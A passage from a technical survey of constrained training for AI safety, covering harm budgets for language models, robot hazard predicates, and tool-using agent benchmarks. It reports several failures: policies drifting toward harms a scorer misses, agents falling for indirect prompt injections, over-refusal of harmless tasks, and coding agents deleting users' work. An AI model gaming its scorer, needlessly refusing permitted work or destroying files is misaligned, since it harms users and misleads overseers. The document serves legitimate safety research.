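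On a harmful prompt, Han's reward is 1 − p, where p is the harm score. The penalty subtracts another λp, for a total of 1 − (1 + λ)p. If two answers have harm scores of 0.1 and 0.3, their rewards at λ = 0 are 0.9 and 0.7. Dividing each reward's difference from the average (±0.1) by the standard deviation (0.1) gives advantages of +1 and −1. At λ = 4, the rewards are 0.5 and −0.5. The differences and the standard deviation are both five times larger, so the advantages are still +1 and −1, and the multiplier has no effect on what the model learns from this pair.

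In Han's runs with standard GRPO, the harm multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without reducing harm. Even with scores corrected for bias, harm on new prompts averaged 10.2 percent, compared with 8.9 percent without a budget.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, had analyzed a related problem in training with several costs. If the program adds up the reward and the penalties before standardizing, it divides everything by one standard deviation that depends on all the multipliers. Raising the multiplier for one cost then also changes the influence of the others. Their method, Constrained GRPO, standardizes the reward and each cost separately and applies the multipliers afterward. In Han's version, with z for a standardized value, the advantage is

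z(reward) − λ z(cost)

For the two answers above, λ = 4 now gives advantages of +5 and −5, so the multiplier has its intended effect.

Girgis and colleagues tested the method on a driving benchmark with costs written in code. They required 99 percent compliance with each of three rules, including staying on the drivable area. In the benchmark's real scenes, compliance with that rule rose from 79 percent before this training to 93 percent when they standardized the terms separately and 89 percent when they standardized the sum. Neither version reached 99 percent, although the costs were exact. PPO-Lagrangian did slightly better overall on the harder synthetic scenes.

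### Correcting the average

To correct the scorer's average, Han had another language model, Qwen3.8-Max, label answers from a training run without budgets. Han fitted a map that converts raw scores to the rates found in the labels. If 2 percent of answers with a refusal score near 0.2 are refusals, the map turns 0.2 into 0.02. The map never reverses the order of two scores. With 200 labels per question, the map reduced the bias to about 0.01.

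The labels came from a whole run because the scorer's bias on harm changed as the policy learned. The scorer underestimated harm by 24 points early in training, but by only 2 points on average over the run. Han used the corrected scores for the penalty and the multiplier but kept the raw scores in the reward, because the map gives many answers the same value, which would remove some of the differences that GRPO learns from.

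The table shows averages over three runs that differ only in their random seeds. HADES is a benchmark that hides harmful intent in optimized images, and Han used none of it for training or calibration. Both budgeted versions use Constrained GRPO's advantage calculation.

| Training | Harm, 1,037 adversarial prompts | Harm, HADES | Refusals, 100 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 48.4% | 3.0% |
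| Standard GRPO, no budget | 8.9% | 28.9% | 1.3% |
| Budgets, raw scores | 7.6% | 23.6% | 2.7% |
| Budgets, calibrated scores | 4.8% | 12.8% | 4.0% |

Calibrated budgets led to less harm than standard GRPO for every seed and on both sets of prompts. On a larger pool of 400 harmless prompts, the model refused at most 2 percent, and its score on a general test of image understanding did not fall. When Han trained a larger model that already met the harm budget, the calibrated multipliers stayed inactive, while training with the raw scores increased harm from 3.7 to 4.7 percent.

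These results are good evidence that calibration reduces harm, but weaker evidence that a developer can choose the final harm rate. The budget applied to training prompts that Han had selected for difficulty, and on the new prompts standard GRPO's harm rate was below 10 percent without a budget. Han also had every training answer labeled in one calibrated run. The harm rate over the last 20 steps of that run was 3.2 percent, well below the 10 percent that Proposition 1 predicts when the multiplier has settled and there is no bias. Eighty steps may have been too few for the multiplier to settle.

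Tighter budgets reduced harm further. In one seed with Jev as the scorer, the harm rate on the new prompts was 12.0 percent with a 20 percent budget, 7.6 percent with a 10 percent budget and 6.5 percent with a 5 percent budget.

### The share of harm the judge missed

Qwen3.8-Max supplied the labels for calibration and judged the final answers. To check it, Han had one person label 200 answers without seeing the model's verdicts. The person agreed with 81 percent of the model's "harmful" labels, and the model caught 72 percent of the answers the person considered harmful.

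The judge's overall rate was still close to the person's (9.9 percent versus 11.2 percent) because its false alarms offset most of its misses. A judge can therefore have a small mean bias and still get many verdicts wrong.

Han used the audit to adjust every model's harm rate, and the models' order stayed the same. One pair of runs preserved the multiplier in another way, by leaving the advantages unscaled. Their adjusted harm rates were 13.6 percent with raw scores and 8.2 percent with calibrated ones. The adjustment assumes that the judge makes similar errors on every model's answers. Fiedler shows that when this assumption fails, sharing a correction between models can reverse a comparison. The risk is greatest when a judge can barely tell good answers from bad, and Han's judge was much better at telling them apart.

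An audit of 200 answers is too small to show which kinds of harm the judge missed. If the misses are spread evenly, the constraint still discourages every kind of harm to some extent, but if they are concentrated in one kind, the constraint may barely penalize it.

### An illustration with a new kind of harm

In the extreme case, a scorer never detects a certain kind of harm. As a hypothetical example, suppose it detects every listed harm perfectly but gives a score of zero to a new kind, which occurs in 5 percent of answers. Its mean bias is then −0.05. With a budget of 10 percent, the multiplier stops changing when listed harms alone reach 10 percent, so the true harm rate is 15 percent.

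A stricter budget of 5 percent would lower the total to 10 percent, but only by reducing the listed harms. If the new kind of harm spread to 20 percent of answers, neither the scorer's average nor the multiplier would change. Han's reward would make the problem worse, because an answer with a harm score of zero earns the full reward of 1, so training would reinforce the new harm as strongly as a refusal.

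Calibration helps only in part, even if the people or models supplying the labels recognize the new harm. Suppose 10 of 100 answers contain listed harms and score high. The other 90 score zero, but 5 of them contain the new harm. The map replaces each of those zeros with 5/90, or about 0.056. The average is now correct at 15 percent, so the multiplier rises. But any such map gives answers with the same score the same penalty, so training doesn't favor a harmless answer over one with the new harm. Instead, training reduces the listed harms to about 4.7 percent, which brings the total down to 10 percent and leaves the new harm about as common as before.

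If the labels miss the same harms as the scorer, calibration does not correct even the total. The measured bias is zero, so the developer expects 10 percent harm when the true rate is 15 percent. Even with perfect labels, false alarms could offset missed harms in the average. A scorer that wrongly flags 5 percent of answers and misses a new harm in another 5 percent has no mean bias.

### How often models share blind spots

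Using a different model for the labels offers limited protection against labelling errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Han's policy, scorer and main judge are all Qwen models. When Han fitted the map to labels from Llama-3.3-70B instead, harm was 6.6 percent, compared with 6.1 percent for the original labels in the same set-up. The result therefore does not depend on one family's labels, but both families may overlook the same harms.

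Two studies of other judging tasks suggest how large this overlap can be. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Together, the models provided about as much information as two independent judges, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared Jev with three language models on grading tasks. On Jev's most confident errors, 96 percent of the language models' verdicts matched its wrong answer, about twice as many as if their errors were independent. The human label may have been debatable in some of these cases.

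*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes safety classifiers with 4 million to 8 billion parameters, all of which detected only about 14 percent of cases of harmful advice. This category was on their list, so listing a harm does not guarantee that a scorer will recognize it.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tested a prompt classifier after removing four risk topics from its training data, an experiment much like the one missing from the Safe RLHF studies. The classifier recognized three of the topics about as well as after full training, but its accuracy on copyright violations fell to 62 percent. In robotics, the hazard detector in *WAtcher* (2026) caught 85 percent of hazards after training on every hazard family, and 61 percent on average when the tested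 family was left out of training.

A scorer will therefore often detect part of a new harm. If it detects 61 percent of a harm that occurs in 5 percent of answers, its bias is only about −0.02, and training discourages the cases it detects. The policy may then shift toward the cases the scorer misses, as may have happened with the first Safe RLHF cost model.

A scorer does not need to identify the type of harm correctly either. *ProGuard* (2025) removed half the categories from several safety taxonomies, and some models then tended to assign harms from the removed categories to familiar ones. This error makes no difference to a single harm budget, because the answer still receives a cost, but it would matter if each category had its own budget.

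### What the gain on HADES says about new harms

The drop on HADES from 28.9 to 12.8 percent is the best evidence in Han's study that the constraint carries over to unfamiliar prompts. The scorer was not used in that test. The policy had learned to decline harmful requests in training and also declined them in a new form.

HADES hides the intent of a request, but the answer is still harmful because it helps with that request, which is what Han's scorer was asked to detect. HADES therefore does not test a kind of harm that the scorer overlooks. A language model also judged the answers, so all the figures would leave out any harm that model can't recognize.

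The model could probably recognize many of these requests before training. When Han instructed the untrained model to decline harmful requests, harm on HADES fell from 48.4 to 12.4 percent, about the same as after calibrated training. But the instruction also made the model refuse 25 percent of the held-out harmless prompts. The main advantage of constrained training was making the model safer with far fewer needless refusals.

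A more basic problem for a general-purpose agent is that Han asked about harmful help only on prompts already known to be harmful. On harmless prompts, the scorer checked only whether the answer was a refusal and whether it was useful. If someone asks an agent to tidy a folder and it deletes the only copy of a contract, none of the cost function's questions cover the loss. A developer could ask about harm after every request, but harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones, so false alarms could use up much of a small budget.

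The scorer would also need to see what the agent did. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) inserted faults into the work of a simulated support agent, some of which left the final reply unchanged. A language model given only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34 and 76 percent of the runs with these faults. It flagged the corresponding faultless runs just as often, because the text was identical. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 faultless runs.

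## SafeVLA: constraints for general-purpose robots

In a simulated house, a program can track every object a robot touches, so a robot that takes open-ended instructions can get the same kind of exact cost signal as a Safety Gym robot. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used such a signal to train a vision-language-action model, a neural network that chooses the robot's next movement from camera images and a written instruction. Their results are the best evidence for the optimistic view, because the robot became much safer without getting measurably worse at its tasks.

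The simulated robot has two cameras, a wheeled base and an arm, and it chooses among 20 actions, such as rolling forward 20 centimeters or closing its gripper. It starts from SPOC, a policy that learned household tasks by imitating expert demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Safety-CHORES from 150,000 computer-generated indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 objects. Its three tasks are finding an object somewhere in the house, picking up an object within view, and fetching, which combines the two. An episode lasts at most 600 steps, and the test houses do not appear in training.

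### Five hazards written as code

Zhang and colleagues define unsafe behavior using safety predicates, which are functions that return 1 when something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise. Some predicates check a single step. They return 1 if the state meets one condition, the action meets another, and the two together create a risk. Other predicates check a sequence of events, such as a push followed by a fall. The benchmark has five types of hazard:

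| Hazard | What the program checks |
|---|---|
| Corners | The robot collides with something in a spot where it can reach few of the surrounding points |
| Blind spots | The robot hits an object that its cameras showed earlier but do not show now |
| Fragile collections | The robot touches and disturbs something in a dense cluster of movable objects |
| Critical points | The robot disturbs an object that was already unstable, such as a knife on the edge of a table |
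| Dangerous equipment | The robot touches and disturbs an item on a fixed list, which includes gas and a handsaw |

Each violation has a cost of 1. If the predicate covers a sequence, the cost is assigned to the last step. The training program adds up the five costs and applies one Lagrange multiplier to the total.

To find unstable objects, the program gives every object in the scene a slight push, runs the physics for a moment, measures how far each object moved, then puts everything back. Nobody could do this in a real home, so the robot has to rely there on the caution it learned in simulation, without this cost signal.

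The code also covers less than the names of the hazards suggest. The check for fragile collections uses the positions of movable objects, regardless of whether they can break. Under the published pseudocode, a robot that knocks over a single, firmly standing vase in the middle of an open room may incur no cost, much like the robot in Safety Gym's Goal1. None of the five hazards involves a person, although Zhang and colleagues list harm to humans among the risks of these robots. The cost therefore omits the rule against striking people, which was the 2019 paper's example of a reusable prohibition.

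### Less harm at no measurable loss

The main comparison is with FLaRe, which starts from the same SPOC policy and uses reinforcement learning to improve task success alone. Zhang and colleagues set the budget at 20 percent of FLaRe's cost. They tested the policies on 200 finding tasks, 171 pick-up tasks and 172 fetching tasks, with these results per episode:

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost, FLaRe | Cost, SafeVLA |
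|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.356 | 1.854 |
| Picking up | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.076 | 0.372 |
| Fetching | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.364 | 8.084 |

Total cost across the three tasks fell by 84 percent. The gains in success are small and could be due to chance, but even equal success would be much better than the result in Safety Gym, where the Lagrangian methods lost most of their reward. One likely reason is that the listed hazards also hinder the task. A robot stuck in a corner wastes steps, and FLaRe failed more often in episodes with higher cost. The robot also had its household skills before the constraint was introduced, whereas Doggo had to learn to walk and avoid hazards at the same time.

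The adjustable multiplier also helped. Zhang and colleagues tried several fixed penalties, and none that met the cost limit matched the multiplier's success rate.

The budget is relative to another robot's behavior, so meeting it does not mean the remaining harm is acceptable. A fetching robot still averages eight or nine violations per episode. It is also unclear whether the robot met the budget, because a fifth of FLaRe's test cost is about 8.7, and the paper gives the fetching cost as 8.084 in one table and 8.984 in another.

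Most of the improvement came from corners and blind spots, which made up 96 percent of FLaRe's cost. SafeVLA reduced their cost from 11.52 to 1.625 per episode. The cost of disturbing fragile collections also fell, from 0.25 to 0.025, but the cost of touching dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065. If these averages cover 200 episodes, the last two amount to only 4 and 13 violations, so the increase may be due to chance. The constraint would permit a real increase, though, because it limits only the total cost.

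Zhang and colleagues chose equal costs for simplicity and note that real deployments need weights for severity.

The worst episodes also improved, although a limit on average cost does not guarantee that. Among the episodes that Zhang and colleagues plotted, no SafeVLA episode had a cost above 10, and SafeVLA's highest cost was about one thirty-fifth of FLaRe's.

### New colors and new rooms

Zhang and colleagues then changed the colors of walls and floors, the lighting, and the materials of objects, separately and then together. In the finding task, SafeVLA's cost rose from 1.854 to between 2.5 and 3.2, which was above the budget of about 2.3 in all four conditions but still far below FLaRe's cost in ordinary scenes. In the fetching task, new colors raised SafeVLA's cost from about 9 to 15.3. SafeVLA therefore keeps most of its learned caution when the scene's appearance changes, but it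 may exceed its budget.

In a separate collection of scenes that includes stores, offices and hospitals, SafeVLA had an average cost of 1.0, compared with 10.5 for FLaRe, and their success rates were about equal (39 and 37 percent). Garbled instructions reduced SafeVLA's success rate on the finding task to 30 percent but raised its cost only to 2.5.

In the "extreme failure" test, Zhang and colleagues gave the robots unfamiliar goals and instructions that made success almost impossible. The average cost was 71.68 for FLaRe, 14.63 for SPOC and 2.20 for SafeVLA. SafeVLA usually explored cautiously for a while and then largely stopped moving. Stopping is the right response here, unlike in Safety Gym, where a robot that stood still had failed to learn its task. It is also useful evidence that the robot's caution does not depend on knowing how to finish the job.

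All these tests change the scene, the instruction or the chance of success, but not the harms. Another test comes closer to covering new kinds of harm. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify types of unsafe event, beyond the original five, in records of the robots' behavior. The new types were improper contact with electrical appliances, pointless repetitive movement, getting stuck in doorways, knocking objects down and hitting walls. SafeVLA had lower costs than FLaRe in all five new categories. In the doorway category, its cost was 0.065 per episode, compared with 1.548 for FLaRe.

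However, the original predicates flagged between 95 and 100 percent of the events in each new category. For example, a robot stuck in a doorway is usually also colliding in a tight space. Training had therefore already penalized nearly all of these events. The test shows that the five predicates cover most of what GPT-4 identified, but it does not show that the robot avoids harms that training did not penalize.

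An experiment on the training scenes suggests that such avoidance would be limited. When Zhang and colleagues used the same constraint but trained the robot in single rooms without the hazardous arrangements, the cost on the object-finding task rose from 1.854 to 5.01, and success fell from 86.5 to 64.5 percent. The robot had seldom met the situations that the cost function was meant to penalize. It also learns less about navigation in simpler rooms, so the missing hazards may not explain the whole difference.

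For the real-world test, the team ran a policy for picking up objects on a machine with two arms and robotic hands. Separate software converted the camera images into the objects' positions and orientations. Zhang and colleagues report that the robot avoided obstacles as it had in simulation. They published videos but did not give the number of trials or the failure rate. They name reliance on simulation as a main limitation.

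### What a clean record can prove

Even a perfect record in a test of this size leaves room for frequent accidents. Suppose a certain accident has probability p in each independent trial. The chance of n trials without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean record at least 5 percent of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a given accident never occurs in n episodes, its true rate is, with 95 percent confidence, no higher than about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 200 clean episodes, the limit is 1.5 percent. At that rate, a robot that fetches ten things a day could have the accident about once a week.

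Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to analyzing such trials, warns that finding no events does not show that a drug is harmless, and that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. For a robot, the equivalent questions are which accidents the simulator can produce and which its predicates can detect. If the simulated houses contain no pets, even a million clean episodes include no relevant trials for estimating how often the robot would run over a cat.

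Physical trials can include hazards that nobody programmed, but they are much more expensive. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that each attempt uses time, equipment and often human supervision, and that a failure may damage something. Ten accident-free trials on a real robot would still be compatible with an accident rate of 26 percent.

### Predicting contact from imagined video

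In 2026, researchers began replacing hand-written predicates with learned estimates. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot arm inside a world model, a neural network that predicts what the cameras will show if the robot makes certain movements. The robot can then practice without hitting anything real. Training has four steps:

1. The policy proposes 16 sequences of movements for the same starting image and instruction.
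2. The world model generates video of what would follow, eight control steps at a time.
3. One network estimates from the video whether the task is succeeding, and another estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step.
4. The policy learns from both estimates through a form of GRPO that standardizes reward and cost separately, as in Constrained GRPO.

The cost of an imagined episode is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and the budget is 0.2. Nobody has to write a rule for recognizing a collision in an image. But the method still depends on the simulator's exact cost, because the contact estimates come from training on simulated episodes that the simulator had labeled, half of them with collisions.

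The experiments compared SafeDojo with SafeVLA's training method, applied to the same starting policy. "Safe success" means completing the task without touching the obstacle. The last row covers five tasks on real robot arms, with ten trials of each.

| Test | Success, SafeVLA | Success, SafeDojo | Safe success, SafeVLA | Safe success, SafeDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles placed as in training | 54.25% | 64.50% | 45.00% | 53.25% |
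| Obstacles in new positions | 56.50% | 57.00% | 49.50% | 49.62% |
| Real robot arms | 40% | 76% | 36% | 70% |

The simulated gain comes mostly from completing more tasks. Averaging the published results for individual tasks gives a collision in 29 percent of SafeVLA's episodes and 27 percent of SafeDojo's with obstacles placed as in training. With obstacles in new positions, SafeVLA collided slightly less often (24 percent versus 26).

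The real-robot results are more impressive, and they include figures for SafeVLA's method that the original paper lacks. Ordinary PPO completed 18 of 50 trials (7 without contact), SafeVLA completed 20 (18 without contact), and SafeDojo completed 38 (35 without contact), although SafeDojo's training included no unsafe data from real robots. Every trial used a box as the obstacle, so the trials test whether a learned cost for one kind of collision carries over from simulation to reality.

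The contact estimates ranked simulated steps well, with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.97, but the budget is hard to interpret. At the chosen stage of training, the average predicted cost was 0.10, half the budget, yet about a quarter of test episodes included a collision. Both can be true because the predicted cost is an average of selected probabilities, not a collision rate. The paper notes that meeting the budget on predicted cost does not establish that the original constraint holds in deployment. It also notes that the labels record only whether contact occurred, so a light touch counts the same as a hard blow.

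### Scoring safety with a rubric

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) uses an existing vision-language model as the scorer. The model rates each camera image against a rubric, a short list of questions with described levels of severity. For a wheeled robot, the questions include how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading toward it and how much room is left to maneuver. Tayal and Nambi weight each question by hand, then calibrate the weighted total using one safe/unsafe label per episode, which they apply to every image in that episode. The result is a safety margin, ℓ, that is positive when an image looks safe and negative when it does not.

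The method also replaces the constraint on average cost with an estimate of whether the robot can still stay safe. Leaving out the discount for later steps, the value of a state s is

V(s) = max over policies of the lowest ℓ that the robot will reach from s

When a car is too close to a wall to stop in time, the present margin is positive but V is negative. Training optimizes only task performance when a learned estimate of V indicates that the robot's intended action is safe, and only safety otherwise. The robot therefore doesn't sacrifice task performance when there is no danger.

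Tayal and Nambi report 57 percent lower cost than SafeVLA on average over five simulated environments, but the costs in their main table work out to a reduction of 47 percent if each environment counts equally, or 55 percent if the costs are added together. On the two tasks from Safety-CHORES, cost was 21 percent lower for finding and 39 percent lower for fetching. The share of episodes that succeeded without any violation rose from 59 to 68 percent for finding and from 34 to 49 percent for fetching.

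The scorer was weak in the hardest cases. On selected images from the wheeled robot just before contact, its AUROC was 0.51, barely better than chance. Adding two questions to the rubric raised this to 0.61. Even so, the trained robot had less than half of SafeVLA's cost in that environment. The scorer may do better on ordinary images, and the method for estimating future safety probably helps too.

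When Tayal and Nambi replaced the rubric with a plain collision signal, cost fell further in two of four environments, from 6.9 to 2.8 for the wheeled robot and from 3.5 to 1.2 for a robot arm. The success rate also fell, from 54 to 31 percent for the wheeled robot and from 45 to 25 percent for the arm. Graded scores seem to help a robot work near obstacles, because a collision signal gives no warning before the robot hits something.

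ShieldVLA uses a scorer that understands images, but it makes little use of the scorer's potential to notice harms that no programmer listed, because the questions in its Safety-CHORES rubric are about SafeVLA's five hazards. A larger model proposed the two extra questions, both about closeness to obstacles, after comparing images that the scorer had ranked in the wrong order according to the episode labels. This procedure can find new signs of a harm that the labels already record, but it will not lead to a question about broken vases if the labels treat them as safe.

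### Completing the task unsafely

SafeVLA's success rate does not measure how often the robot finished a task safely, since a robot can damage something on the way to its goal. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Despite the name, a different team built the benchmark, and SafeVLA is not among the 24 policies they tested. They used existing simulated tabletop and kitchen tasks without changing them, and checked each episode against up to eight safety rules.

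The rules limit contact force, how far the robot may move an object it was not asked to touch, and how far it may tilt something it is carrying. They also cover dropped objects, excessive force in the robot's joints, and collisions between parts of the robot. Each rule applies only to tasks where it makes sense. For example, the tilt limit doesn't apply when the robot has to slide a bottle into a wine rack.

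Fifteen of the tabletop policies completed more than 90 percent of their tasks, but each broke a safety rule in 18 to 28 percent of episodes. In the kitchen, each policy broke a rule in 38 to 56 percent of its successful episodes. Among five kitchen policies tested under the same conditions, success ranged from 43 to 82 percent, while the share of safe episodes stayed between 49 and 52 percent. The most successful policy therefore also completed the task unsafely most often.

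Fan and colleagues based the thresholds on safety standards, hardware limits and other outside references. The main ones are 200 newtons for contact force, 5 millimeters for moving other objects and 15 degrees for tilting. Different thresholds would change these percentages, although moderate changes had little effect on how the policies ranked. Some violations may be unavoidable. In one kitchen task, every policy broke a rule each time it successfully moved an object from a drawer to the counter. The benchmark's scenes contain no people, and its rules do not cover burns or actual spills.

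Safety labels can improve even a policy that almost always succeeds. Fan and colleagues collected 607 pairs of successful episodes, one safe and one unsafe from the same starting position, and trained a policy to prefer the safe one. On new starting positions, the share of safe episodes rose from 85.0 to 90.8 percent on average, while success fell from 99.5 to 98.7 percent. A reward for success alone could not have produced this preference, because both episodes in each pair had succeeded.

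Researchers could also use these rules to test for harms that the training constraints don't list, a test missing from the work on SafeVLA. The SafeDojo experiments applied SafeVLA's training method to tasks derived from the same tabletop benchmark that Fan and colleagues used, and penalized only contact with obstacles. Checking those policies for tilted cups and excessive force would show whether learning to avoid one kind of harm makes a robot more or less careful about others.

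## Language-model agents that use tools

An agent that uses software tools takes many steps and can do damage at any of them, as a robot can, and it also handles requests in ordinary language that no programmer anticipated, as a chatbot does. Few researchers have tried constrained training on such agents. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct trial in *GPAGENTBENCH-2K*, in which the agent plays a general practitioner (GP), the doctor who sees patients first and refers some to specialists.

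### A simulated doctor with six actions

The benchmark has 2,428 cases from records of real GP visits, and two senior physicians had to approve every one. A language model plays the patient, who may be impatient, forgetful or confused. The agent has at most ten turns. It can ask questions, examine the patient or order tests. It then either refers the patient, which ends the consultation, or states a diagnosis and prescribes a treatment. The program blocks actions that come in the wrong order, such as treatment before diagnosis.

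A second language model compares the diagnosis and treatment with those in the record. A correct diagnosis earns 5 points and a correct treatment 3. There are two costs, both computed by the environment:

- The safety cost is 1 if the agent ends the consultation in the wrong way and 0 otherwise. It covers missed referrals, where the agent treats a patient who needed a specialist, and needless referrals, where it sends away a patient whom a GP could have treated. The budget is zero.
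- The test cost is the price of the tests ordered, taken from a fixed list on which a CT scan costs $500. The budget is an average of $100 per consultation.

Chen and colleagues trained one copy of the small model Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary GRPO, using a single number that combined rewards and penalties, and another with Constrained GRPO. They tested both agents on 485 new cases, 201 of which called for a referral.

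| Agent | Correct diagnoses | Missed referrals | Needless referrals | Average test cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.4% | 89.6% | 21.1% | $445 |
| GRPO, combined reward | 48.5% | 83.6% | 28.5% | $438 |
| Constrained GRPO | 52.2% | 82.1% | 26.1% | $435 |

Constrained GRPO did better than the combined reward in every column. But the reduction in missed referrals was three patients out of 201, which chance could easily produce, and the constrained agent still failed to refer more than four in five of the patients who needed it. In one successful case, a patient had blood in the stool and an examination found an irregular mass in the rectum. The constrained agent referred the patient urgently, whereas the untrained agent diagnosed cancer and tried to treat it in the GP's office.

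### Why the gain was so small

The constrained agent spent more than four times its test budget, and only $10 less than before training. This overspending is the best evidence that something went wrong in training itself, because spending less than $100 doesn't require the medical judgment needed to recognize who needs a specialist. The model Kimi K2.6 spent $34 per consultation without any training on the benchmark. The constrained agent's multiplier may have risen too slowly, or training may have ended too early.

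The safety multiplier could never fall because its budget was zero, and Chen and colleagues capped it at 6 to keep training stable. Once it reaches the cap, it stays there as a fixed penalty, so the experiment provides little evidence about the benefit of an adjusting multiplier.

Constrained GRPO also learns only from differences between attempts at the same case. Suppose the agent refers a certain high-risk patient 10 percent of the time, and training compares four attempts. There is about a 66 percent chance (0.9⁴) that none of them ends in a referral. When that happens, all four have the same safety cost, so the standardized cost is zero for each and even a multiplier of 6 has no effect. An agent that almost never refers anyone therefore gets few chances to learn when it should.

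A larger model might not have solved the problem. Chen and colleagues also tested 16 existing models without training them. The next table restates some of their results as the share of patients each model referred. The last column may include consultations that ran out of turns.

| Model | Referred, among patients who needed it | Referred, among patients who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B after constrained training | 18% | 26% |
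| Qwen2.5-72B | 45% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 42% |

The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 missed far fewer referrals than the untrained small one, but mainly because it referred more patients overall, both those who needed a referral and those who did not. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro was only slightly more likely to refer a patient who needed it than one who did not. Successors to these models may do better, but the task is probably a large part of the reason that models of such different ability all separate the two groups so poorly. Symptoms alone may not determine some of the right answers, since Chen and colleagues note that referral norms depend on the institution.

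The safety cost makes learning even harder because it counts both errors equally, although a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary appointment. An agent that never referred anyone would be wrong about 41 percent of the test patients, while the constrained agent was wrong about 49 percent. If a model cannot tell which patients need a referral, the safest policy by this measure is to treat everyone rather than refer anyone. A referral also ends the consultation before the agent can earn the reward for a diagnosis. Separate budgets for the two errors would at least stop the agent from trading one for the other.

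These problems make the trial weak evidence against constrained training. Like the camera-based robots in CRAX, the agent had an exact cost but often failed to recognize the situations that would incur it.

The safety cost also leaves out an obvious medical harm, because it is zero when the agent rightly keeps a patient but prescribes something dangerous. The treatment score is also zero in that case, the same as for irrelevant advice.

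### Comparing whole episodes in pairs

In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a wider range of decisions than medical referral, using about 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments, with eight categories of risk. Some tasks are harmful, some are harmless, and some can be done either safely or unsafely. In their method, MOSAIC, the agent writes a plan at each step and can then add a separate safety check. It next calls a tool, gives its final answer or refuses. Refusing is also a tool call, which requires a reason and ends the episode.

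For each task, the agent makes four attempts. GPT-4o reads them two at a time, including the intermediate actions, and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt gets 1 point for each comparison it wins and half a point for each tie, so its total lies between 0 and 3. The full reward is:

reward = comparison points + format points − length penalty

The format term is worth up to 2 points for output that a program can parse. The length penalty applies to turns longer than 400 tokens (words or parts of words) and grows with each additional token.

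This is a combined reward with no separate cost or budget. A developer couldn't add a budget using the comparison points alone, because setting the multiplier requires a rate of harm, which the points don't measure. Six comparisons always distribute six points among four attempts, so the average is 1.5 whether all four attempts were harmless or all four were disastrous. Safe RLHF solved the same problem by asking evaluators for a safe/unsafe label along with each ranking.

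Agarwal and colleagues tested four models on benchmarks they had not used in training. AgentHarm pairs harmful tasks with similar harmless ones. Agent Security Bench includes indirect prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in a tool's output. The table shows results before and after training.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Indirect injections that succeeded |
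|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 40% → 33% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 46% → 43% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 28% → 39% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 30% → 18% |

Training made Qwen2.5-7B safer, halving its AgentHarm harm score from 0.18 to 0.09. Phi-4, which had refused many harmless tasks, became more useful but also easier to attack. With a combined reward, the judge's preferences determine this trade-off. Constrained training with a limit on successful attacks might have prevented Phi-4's loss of safety, but nobody has run that comparison on these tasks, so the results are not evidence for or against it. They do show that a judge of whole episodes can provide a useful training signal for agents.

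The figures come from one training run per model. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the run for Qwen2.5-7B six times, the share of harmful tasks refused ranged from 75 to 94 percent, so small differences in the table mean little. The effect of the separate safety check is clearer, since the same model refused only 59 percent of harmful tasks without it. However, without the check, the model also fell for fewer indirect injections (24 percent instead of 33). Qwen3-4B-Thinking also improved even though it wrote the check on only 0.1 percent of turns.

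Training also carried over to PrivacyLens, a benchmark that measures whether an agent reveals private information while doing a task. After training, Qwen2.5-7B leaked information in 26 percent of cases, down from 32 percent, and its answers were slightly more helpful. Phi-4's leak rate fell from 38 to 32 percent but barely changed among its helpful answers. The training did not focus on privacy leaks, but the judge was instructed only to pick the safer and more appropriate attempt, so it could have penalized them anyway. The improvement may therefore be due more to the judge's broad instructions than to the agent generalizing to a harm it was not trained to avoid.

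Instructions alone also had a large effect. Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the MOSAIC prompt and the refusal tool without training. Both models went from refusing no harmful tasks on AgentHarm to refusing more than 90 percent, but they also began to refuse 19 and 24 percent of the harmless tasks.

### Training an agent to leave the user's files alone

OpenAI has trained its coding agent, Codex, to avoid destroying users' work, a harm that a program can check for. Coding agents can delete files and undo changes, and even a simple request like "clean the folder" may lead them to delete work permanently. OpenAI noticed that its models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across changes the user had made during the task.

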